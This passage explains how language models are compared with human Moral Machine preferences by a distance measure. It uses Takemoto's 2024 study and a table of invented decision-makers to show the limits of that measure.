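The same human effects have become a yardstick for language models. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto described Moral Machine dilemmas in words, had several models choose, and calculated an AMCE for each attribute from their answers. A list of such effects can be compared with the human list through the ordinary distance between two points:

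D = √[Σ (a(k) − h(k))²],

where a(k) is the model's effect for attribute k and h(k) the human one. Takemoto found that the models mostly agreed with people about sparing humans and larger groups, though some deviated on other attributes, and that their preferences tended to be more uncompromising than human ones. A scaling study from January 2026 compared models of different sizes by their distance from the human average.

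The invented cases in the table help show how to read the distance. They use the worldwide effects given earlier for species, number, age, status, fitness and sex.

| Invented decision-maker | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Matches people on species, number, age and status, but favors large people and men | 0.40 |
| Matches people on species, number and age, and ignores status, fitness and sex | 0.40 |
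| Has the same priorities as people, with half the noise | 0.61 |
| Matches people on species and number, and ignores all personal features | 0.63 |
| Always saves humans, larger groups and the young, and ignores the rest | 0.92 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 1.00 |

A small distance shows that the model's average choices on these dilemmas resemble those of the Moral Machine's visitors. The model is therefore not choosing at random or reversing a strong preference, and it may be useful for predicting how such visitors would respond as a group. The effects were published years ago, so a model may have learned about them from its training text. Telling whether it has learned anything more general would require a test with new attributes.

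A model's distance from the average does not measure its moral quality. A model that disfavors women and fit people gets the same score as one that gives no weight to status, fitness or sex. A model that ignores all personal features, as the German rule requires, is further from the average than either. To come closer, it would have to favor executives over homeless people, the one preference that visitors' own slider settings contradicted.

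A small distance from the human average also does not mean that a model chooses like a person. The fifth decision-maker in the table follows three clear rules that many people would recognize, yet its distance is almost as large as the coin's. The human average combines millions of people, some firm and some undecided, and few of them may be close to it. Studies that use this measure should therefore also report how far individual respondents, or at least individual countries, are from the average, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a distance of 0.4 is large.
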